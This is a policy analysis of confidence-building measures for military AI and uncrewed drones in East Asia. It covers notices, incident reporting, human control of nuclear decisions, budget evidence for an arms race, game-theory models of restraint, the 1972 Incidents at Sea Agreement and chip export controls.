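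OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list the measures participants proposed, including crisis hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models and joint exercises. They favour voluntary measures because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and governments can revise such measures faster than a treaty. However, governments can also abandon voluntary measures faster than they can leave a treaty.

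CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, applies these ideas to drones at sea and in the air around China. Shugart thinks lethal autonomous weapons are close to inevitable there because each side would jam the other's radio links in a war, so he prefers rules for encounters over a ban.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Could another state check it? | Who would have to join |
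|---|---|---|---|
| Publish doctrine and review procedures | Who approves a weapon, and after which tests | That a procedure exists, but not that officers follow it | Any state can start alone; China has published least of the major powers |
| Agree on definitions | Almost nothing secret | There is nothing to inspect | China and the United States first |
| Give notice of exercises | Place, time and purpose | Mostly | China, Japan, Taiwan, the Koreas and the United States |
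| Mark or signal autonomous craft | That a craft has no crew, or has lost its link | The signal, but not the software behind it | Every navy in shared waters |
| Keep craft out of agreed areas | Which waters a state will leave alone | On the surface, yes; underwater, rarely | The rival claimants |
| Share incident reports | How systems fail | Only for incidents that others saw | China, the United States and the states whose ships meet theirs |
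| Keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Little | No | China and North Korea, with the United States and Russia |

### Procedures and definitions

A state can easily publish its review procedure without a partner. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with how the United States handles legal reviews of weapons. It urges other countries to conduct them but does not share its own results. Kahl similarly suggests that the United States and China exchange their testing principles and document their "processes (not code)".

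The drawback is that a rival that learns to test better will have better weapons. A government has to decide whether it would rather face reliable enemy drones or accident-prone ones. In peacetime the reliable ones are probably safer, because a malfunction beside a destroyer in the Taiwan Strait could start a fight that neither side wanted. In a war, the government might prefer to face the accident-prone ones.

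In *Trust by Design?*, a brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan (2025) proposes voluntary annual reports on doctrine, AI systems and safeguards, which an international registry, perhaps under the UN, could collect. "Trust by design" means building the grounds for trust into a system, and into the organisation that uses it, from the start. Marijan also wants armed forces to disclose how quickly operators make decisions and how they are trained. The average time operators spend on each target would be more informative than another list of principles, although outsiders could not confirm it.

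Marijan expects pressure on the holdouts to grow as more countries publish. East Asia offers little support for this yet, since the United States and Japan have published but China has not.

Agreeing on definitions would reveal even less. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that the lack of shared meanings for terms such as "human control" still hinders common standards. The glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue only partly fills the gap. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, it consists of two parallel lists, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. It therefore shows each side what the other means without committing either to a common meaning.

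Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) has an American author, Melanie Sisson, and a Chinese one, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang wants the US and Chinese governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Both governments would lose that flexibility, which may be why neither has publicly endorsed the idea.

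A definition would also need something an official could measure, such as a minimum time for review. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese member of the dialogue, argues in a reply to Sisson that a state must be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it.

### Signals and closed areas

A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles under it. A light indicating that a craft is operating autonomously can't be verified by sight in the same way, because a navy could leave it on while an operator steers or turn it off when nobody does. Many craft also change modes during a single patrol. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as having no signal.

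Shugart says outsiders can't readily verify whether a craft is autonomous. His recommendations rely more on visible conduct. They include radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach uncrewed ones, a way to indicate that a craft is out of control, and a promise not to blind an uncrewed craft's navigation sensors. A signal for lost control would help a captain decide whether a boat's sudden turn was an attack. It would also show a rival when the boat was easiest to seize. A navy might fake the signal to excuse a deliberate approach, but not often, because other navies would soon stop believing it if boats repeatedly reported losing control near the Senkakus.

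Proposals differ on self-defence. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a government could announce that its autonomous ships will return fire but never fire first. If every state did the same, none of these ships would start a battle. Kahl wants a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, which rules out automatic return fire. Kahl's rule is safer if the software mistakes a flare or a collision for an attack. However, a ship without a radio link could not defend itself, so navies would be tempted to abandon the rule as soon as jamming began. Outsiders could not tell which rule a ship followed until someone fired.

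Closing some areas to autonomous weapons would prevent some encounters. Marijan suggests that certain Asian powers agree not to deploy autonomous naval vehicles along disputed borders. Such an agreement around the Senkakus would conflict with Japan's position that there is no dispute to resolve. Horowitz and Scharre also mention exclusive economic zones. China might like that idea because it objects to American surveillance in its zone, but the United States would reject it because it would restrict that surveillance. The Korean demilitarised zone is a better candidate because both sides accept its boundaries.

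If such a ban covered only autonomous craft, nobody could enforce it, because remotely piloted craft look the same. A ban on all uncrewed craft would be much easier to check, but Japan would lose cheap patrols in the places where it most wants them.

### Incident reports

A report of a near miss can help other armed forces avoid the same mistake, but it can also show a rival how to cause it. If South Korea reported that its drones lost track of small boats in fog, North Korea would know to wait for fog. Kahl suggests a common system for classifying failures, with agreed definitions of accidental, unauthorised and intentional acts. Governments could then report the type of failure without revealing most of the technical cause. Other states would have no way to check for near misses that only the country involved had witnessed.

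In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent forum modelled on the two countries' maritime safety talks. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world, which would include drones.

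Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, especially automated cyber exchanges. One country's defensive software might respond to suspicious activity in a way that the other country mistakes for an attack. According to AsiaOne, a caller could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because a duty officer might be able to send it without waiting for the leadership.

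The officer receiving the call would also need to know that it was real, because AI can now imitate a person's voice. Kahl wants both countries to promise not to fake each other's communications and to agree on ways to verify text and voice messages. These steps are cheap and reveal no weapons secrets, so they would be a good place to start.

### Nuclear decisions

The Lima statement of 2024 commits the United States and China to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Stokes (2025) proposes extending this commitment to other nuclear powers and working out how to implement and verify it. North Korea would be the most important addition in East Asia and probably the hardest to persuade, since its 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system.

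The Soviet Union reportedly had a partly automated system, Perimeter, meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed its leaders. A serious argument for such systems is that a government that trusts one has less reason to launch in a hurry when a warning is unclear. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that giving them up could therefore make a first strike more tempting in a crisis. But a single software fault could start a nuclear war. Horowitz and Scharre also note that a state that cheated on a promise of human control would do limited harm to the other signatories, since most states would sign only if they already kept humans in charge.

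More recent proposals also cover attacks on the other side's nuclear command. Sisson wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on it, and Jiang wants a ban on autonomous attacks against it, according to AsiaOne. The reason is that a government might not know whether an intrusion was a malfunction or the start of a war. Nobody could inspect the cyber weapons to check compliance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes agreed red lines of this sort as too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

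### A notice for fifty uncrewed vessels

Kahl proposes that the United States and China notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards. Sun would add notice of deployments. Suppose Japan's navy wants to test 50 small uncrewed vessels in the East China Sea and tells China first. In the fictional notice below, the 42-day notice period and the observers come from the Vienna Document, and the coordinates come from the navigational warnings that governments already broadcast before live firing.

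| Field | Entry | How China could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and contact | Japan's Maritime Self-Defense Force; telephone number and radio frequency of a duty officer who answers day and night | Call the officer |
| Dates | Sent 1 March 2027; trial from 12 to 16 April, in daylight | Radar and satellite images |
| Area | A rectangle of 60 by 40 kilometres, about 150 kilometres west of Kyushu, with the coordinates of each corner | Radar, satellite images and patrol ships |
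| Vessels | 50, each six metres long, with a number and an orange band on the hull; names of two crewed support ships | Observers at the launch; radar would probably miss some |
| Purpose | Searching an area in formation with weak radio links | Partly, from the vessels' movements |
| Weapons | None | Observers on board; satellite images would not be enough |
| Control | Software steers; one operator supervises ten vessels | On trust |
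| Conduct | Vessels stay 1,000 metres from other ships and point no fire-control radar at them | Ships nearby, during the trial |
| Lost link | Vessel stops within a minute and shows two red lights, one above the other | Observers can ask for a demonstration |
| Software | One version throughout, with no updates | On trust |
| Observers | Two officers each from China, Singapore, South Korea and the United States | By attending |
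| Follow-up | Report within 30 days on collisions, lost links and unexpected behaviour | Only for what observers saw |

The place and time are easiest to confirm. Each vessel could broadcast its position, as merchant ships do, and China could compare the broadcasts with its own radar. The number of vessels is harder to confirm, and Shugart warns against relying on it. Satellites pass over only at intervals, and a six-metre boat is easy to lose among the waves, so an observer has to count the boats at the quay. The observer could also look for gun mounts, but would have to open the hull to rule out explosives.

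The observers could not confirm who or what was steering. They could ask Japan to cut one vessel's radio link. If the vessel kept searching, it would clearly have some autonomy. If it stopped, they still could not rule out autonomy, because it might behave differently another time or with different software.

Japan could strengthen the software entry by adding a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate and that changes if the file does. The hash reveals nothing about how the software works. If a vessel later hit a Chinese ship, Japan could show the file to a neutral expert, who would check it against the hash in the notice. A match would show that Japan had not rewritten the file after the accident, but it would not prove that the vessel had been running that file.

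The drawback of the notice is that a Chinese captain who knows the vessels keep 1,000 metres away can force them to move by sailing straight at them. Shugart notes that a navy may provoke an uncrewed craft to study its reaction. But any patrol ship could discover the distance in an afternoon, and Japan could set a different one for wartime.

In return, if a vessel drifted out of the area, a Chinese captain would know what the red lights meant and which number to call. Japan would also give the size of the area, a detail it found missing when a Chinese warship announced flight training in December 2025.

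China might distrust an invitation to send observers. According to Shugart, it tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side, wants trust to be established first, and prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. This last preference is a reason to invite several navies. Including Taiwan would be harder, because Beijing would object to Taiwanese officers on a support ship. Japan could publish the area, dates and emergency frequency in an ordinary navigational warning, which ships from Taiwan would receive without anyone having to recognise its government.

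### Are unverifiable promises worthless?

Critics have a strong precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Fujimoto and Benz argue that the convention is hard to verify because too many governments and companies do the research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, and concede that arms control without credible verification may do little for security.

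Supporters reply that a promise creates an expectation, so other states can recognise a breach. If a vessel that Japan had declared unarmed blew up beside a Chinese ship, Japan could not claim that China had misunderstood, and few navies would believe Japan's next notice. Promises can also matter inside a government because, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, an official who wants more testing can cite what the minister has said in public.

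This reply works only if some visible act, such as coming within 1,000 metres of a ship, would break the promise. By contrast, the Shenzhen understanding, as the US Treasury secretary described it, requires that humans be "involved" in military decisions, and outsiders could hardly ever show that a decision was made without human involvement.

It also depends on how much the other side risks by believing the promise. A captain who holds fire because he sees two red lights risks one ship. China could benefit from the notice without giving up any weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the AI channel between the United States and China likewise restrains neither country's AI.

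Shugart would even let either side suspend most of his measures at any time. He accepts that governments might ignore them in a crisis, but a navy that openly suspended its rules for uncrewed vessels would at least be warning its neighbours to keep their distance.

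## Is there an AI arms race in East Asia, and has any agreement slowed it?

East Asia's armed forces are clearly expanding and competing to adopt AI, but the evidence for an AI arms race in the strict sense is weaker. No agreement is publicly known to have cancelled, capped or delayed a military AI programme in the region. Advance notice of a trial can make it less alarming, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. For example, if Japan notified China of a trial with 50 uncrewed vessels, Japan could still build 500 more and China could respond with 1,000.

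### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace set out three conditions for an arms race. The states must be rivals with roughly comparable capabilities, whose defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must be rising unusually fast at the same time. The rivalry, rather than domestic pressures, must be causing the rise. Wallace treated growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation as normal and growth above 10 per cent as a sign of a race. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

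Paul Scharre applies these conditions in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He accepts that the United States and China are rivals in Wallace's sense, but finds that they do not meet the condition on spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", won by whichever organisation learns to use the technology.

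He also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that a navy using it to schedule repairs is not racing anyone. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that there are so many possible measures, from deployed systems to business adoption, that choosing among them selectively can support any conclusion. CEPA also notes that the leading AI companies are not building weapons. The distinction between AI companies and weapons makers has become less clear since American forces used Claude in Iran.

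AI's small share of military budgets is weaker evidence against an arms race than it looks. Software is cheap compared with ships, so an armed force could change how it fights by spending 1 per cent of its budget on AI. Accountants may also record the software in a missile as part of the missile. Scharre himself describes a danger that could arise even if budgets stayed flat. Each side automates more decisions to keep up with the other, until people can no longer follow the fighting and neither side has gained an advantage. He compares this to the way predators and prey evolve in response to each other.

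### What the budgets show

The best comparable figures, from SIPRI (2026), cover military spending as a whole. The yearly averages below are calculated from its ten-year totals, and all changes are adjusted for inflation.

| State | Spending in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Average yearly change, 2016–25 | Share of GDP, 2016 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (estimate) | $336 billion | +7.4% | +5.5% | 1.7%, 1.7% |
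| Japan | $62.2 billion | +9.7% | +5.4% | 0.9%, 1.4% |
| South Korea | $47.8 billion | +2.6% | +3.0% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Taiwan | $18.2 billion | +14% | +5.3% | 1.8%, 2.1% |
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | +1.2% | 3.4%, 3.1% |

Over the decade, defence spending in China, Japan and Taiwan grew slightly faster than Wallace's normal rate but well below his threshold for a race. Growth is speeding up, though. China's increase in 2025 was its largest in ten years, Taiwan's was its largest since at least 1988, and Japan now spends a bigger share of its economy on defence than at any time since 1958. Spending in South East Asia also rose by 15 per cent in 2025, although few people would say Indonesia and Vietnam are in an arms race.

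Military spending as a share of GDP also counts against a classic arms race, in which each side spends a growing share of its national income on weapons. China's share has not changed in a decade, so its military spending has grown roughly in step with its economy. The shares of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have risen. China's steady share gives them little reassurance, because 1.7 per cent of such a large economy still buys many ships.

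The American figure is misleading. It fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American spending. Xiao Liang of SIPRI told DW that the decline was already reversing. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and the total could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. An increase of that size would far exceed Wallace's threshold, though the war in the Middle East would explain part of it.

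Figures for AI and uncrewed systems are scarce. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, a little over 1 per cent of its budget. Japan set aside about 100 billion yen that year, about 1 per cent of its defence budget, for SHIELD, its planned coastal-defence network of drones. China publishes no comparable figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether both sides' spending on military AI is rising abnormally fast, and any firm claim that there is or is not an AI arms race is partly a guess.

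### Who is responding to whom

Official documents provide better evidence of a reaction. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon justified its Replicator drone programme by citing China's advantage in numbers. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of using technological innovation to pursue absolute military superiority, and warned that China itself risked falling a generation behind.

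SIPRI attributes Japan's build-up to concerns about China and North Korea, South Korea's to North Korean missiles, and Taiwan's to larger and more complex Chinese drills around the island. These are all responses to rivals. A shortage of recruits gives Japan and South Korea another reason to buy uncrewed systems, but Wallace would exclude it because it is a domestic problem. Allies also drive some of the growth. Diego Lopes da Silva of SIPRI told TRT World that Japan and the Philippines are spending more partly because they are unsure of American support, and that the Trump administration is pressing its allies to spend more. Japan's defence ministry wants to adopt AI faster partly to keep up with American forces.

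*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), is about the most advanced general AI, but its argument also applies to drones. The paper finds it far from clear that the United States and China are racing, because the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing and China does not obviously behave as if it were trying to win. However, China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that a race is under way. Lawfare reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said there is a race in military AI, adding that "speed wins".

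East Asia has a security dilemma in military AI, alongside a general military build-up that is beginning to look like an arms race around Taiwan. Whether governments can negotiate a way out depends on what each expects to gain by developing military AI without an agreement.

### When talk can help

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to arm their uncrewed boats. The numbers below show how much A values each outcome, and B sees the choice in the same way. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such values.

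| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A arms | 3 | 2 |

A prefers mutual restraint, which saves money and avoids accidents, but fears being the only one without armed boats. Let *p* be the probability that B restrains. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* to A, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3.

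If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will show restraint, A arms, because arming has an expected value of 2.6 and restraint 2.4. If B reasons the same way, they get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both showing restraint. If a notice or a visit raises A's estimate to 70 per cent, restraint becomes slightly better, at 2.8 against 2.7. Early warning also helps, because if A would notice B arming in time to catch up, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint would then be A's better choice whenever it thought B more likely than not to show restraint.

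If arming alone is instead worth 5, perhaps because A could seize the disputed islands, the value of arming becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* for every probability. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, it would get 5 by arming and only 4 by restraining. A would therefore arm however much it trusted B, and reassurance could even be harmful, because it would persuade A that an attack would succeed.

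In this second case, A needs to expect a penalty for arming alone. An expected loss of 2 would reduce its payoff from 5 to 3 and make trust useful again. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be 4. B could also penalize A by arming permanently once A cheated. A would then gain 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year, which would leave it worse off unless it cares very little about the future. But B would have to detect the cheating, which is difficult when the change is in software.

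Game theorists call the first case an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The uses of military AI do not all fall into the same one:

- **Nuclear command** is closest to the assurance game. A government that alone let software launch its weapons would gain little and might start a war by accident. North Korea, whose law provides for automatic retaliation, may be an exception.
- **Armed drones** are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, at least around Taiwan, where a large advantage in drones could decide a battle. Taiwan's values also differ from China's. It would want drones even if China gave up its own, because China has more of almost everything else. Rules for how drones behave in peacetime are an assurance game, since no navy gains much from a collision.
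- **Decision support** changes with the situation. In a war, the side that finds targets faster has an advantage that the other cannot easily see or punish. In a crisis short of war, both may prefer to take their time, provided the other does too.

Officials' beliefs about these values matter more than the true numbers. Calling the competition a race is dangerous in practice because an official who is convinced that speed wins will treat every use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, even where speed brings little benefit.

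### Has anyone held back because of an agreement?

The inter-Korean agreement of 2018 is the closest East Asia has come to an agreement that slows an AI arms race. Its no-fly zones restricted where the two armies flew drones but not how many they built, and the zones lasted only until 2023. Neither the United States nor China has announced a change to any programme as a result of the Lima statement on nuclear decisions. The US drone programme Replicator missed its target, but not because of any agreement.

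Governments have probably not dropped many projects quietly, because they usually want something in return for a concession and so have a reason to publicise it.

Almost all of the region's arrangements are confidence-building measures and do not try to limit weapons, so it is fairer to judge them by whether they change how armed forces behave.

### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement changed

The best evidence is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which followed a decade in which American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft staged simulated attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes over an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and banned simulated attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it also generally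 required three to five days' notice of dangerous activities and set up a yearly meeting to review incidents.

Within two years of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them.

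The yearly meetings probably account for much of the agreement's effect. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a dispute in spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy complained of eight incidents around one of its ships in the Barents Sea and considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the proper place to complain, and the delegation went to Moscow. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets objected.

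Later that year a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American admiral in charge of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that he told the Soviets to "cut it out" and that they did.

The agreement's effect is easy to overstate. The figures of 100 and 40 are second-hand, since Pedrozo takes them from a 2009 article, and much of the other testimony comes from American officers. Relations were already improving in 1972. Incidents had also dropped sharply from late 1968 to the end of 1969 without any agreement, as Mark Redden and Phillip Saunders note in a study for the National Defense University in Washington. But that improvement ended in 1970. After the 1972 agreement, the navies were still responding to each other's complaints in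 the early 1980s, when political relations were very bad, so détente cannot explain why they did so. Even with the agreement in place, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

The agreement did not stop the build-up. The American battle force grew from 479 ships in 1980 to 565 in 1988, according to Pentagon figures in Maritime Reporter (1989). The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, concludes that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension behind it. A drone agreement in East Asia would probably have a similar effect. It would still be worth having because it would reduce collisions, even as the number of drones grew.

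Copying the agreement has not always worked. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, observe that incidents have apparently increased even as similar bilateral agreements have spread, and they expect more incidents as more navies encounter each other. Pedrozo opposed a version with China, partly because civilian law-enforcement ships and fishing boats did most of the harassing. The United States and China agreed on rules of behaviour two years later, but the rules left out coast guards, so Pedrozo's objection still applies.

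Redden and Saunders identify three main reasons why Moscow signed: both sides feared escalation, both were by then spying on each other at sea in similar ways, and relations were improving. They found all three too weak between the United States and China, and China sometimes deliberately used the risk of a collision to discourage American patrols. But they expected some of this to change over 10 to 15 years as the Chinese navy grew and sailed further from home. That period is now ending, and China has more ships for others to harass. Its interest in a crisis memorandum in 2026 may mean its view has changed.

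### Denying a rival the technology

A government that does not trust its rival to show restraint can try to block the rival's progress. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The rule targets a gap in earlier controls, which had let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they could not import.

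China proposed its own export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies could still offer foreigners access to a model through a website or app, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

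Both measures restrict what others can obtain but do not limit what the American or Chinese armed forces may build at home, so neither is restraint in the game's sense.

The case for denial is that it needs no trust, so it can work in a prisoner's dilemma. There is some evidence that it slows development. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) said that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Some Americans also argue that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead that way, and Hegseth's insistence on speed suggests that they are right.

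The case against chip controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chips and to see the United States as set on keeping it weak, which leads each side to expect less restraint from the other. The 2021 commission recommended tighter controls together with a five-fold rise in military AI spending, so Beijing can reasonably read the controls as part of an attempt to win the arms race. Taiwan makes this worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the fewer of them China can buy, the less it would lose if a war stopped production.

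American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues cite repeated loosening of the controls, including permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. Less than a year after the H200 decision, the new rule tightened the controls.

Denying access to advanced chips probably slows development of the largest models, which matter most for intelligence analysis and for advising commanders. It will do much less to slow drones, including uncrewed boats, because a small chip is enough to steer one. It may therefore barely affect the weapons most likely to collide, while making an agreement about them harder to reach.

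### Restraint without an agreement

Armed forces sometimes hold back for their own reasons. Cost used to be one of the strongest, since few states could afford a fleet of stealth bombers. Cheap drones weaken that constraint, and tight budgets may now encourage automation. SIPRI notes that Russia has turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons to limit the cost of its war in Ukraine, and Taiwan wants drones for much the same reason.

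Technical failure delays programmes but seldom ends them. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all, but the Pentagon still went ahead. Armed forces are used to fatal accidents, which caused nearly a third of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. Losing a few drone boats, which carry no crew, is unlikely to stop a programme that commanders want.

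Fear of losing control may be the most promising restraint, because commanders want weapons they can control. China's Communist Party has particular reason to worry about this. But governments also fear being slower than a rival, and one that is losing a war may accept a weapon it does not fully trust. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, raised the problem of speed when he asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

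In peacetime, though, the same fear can lead to an agreement. During the talks before 1972, a Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that Soviet naval leaders worried that some of their young captains lacked the maturity or skill to sail close to American ships. The interpreter said this was why Moscow had finally accepted the offer to negotiate. An admiral who is unsure how a new drone boat will behave near a foreign destroyer has a similar reason to want rules.
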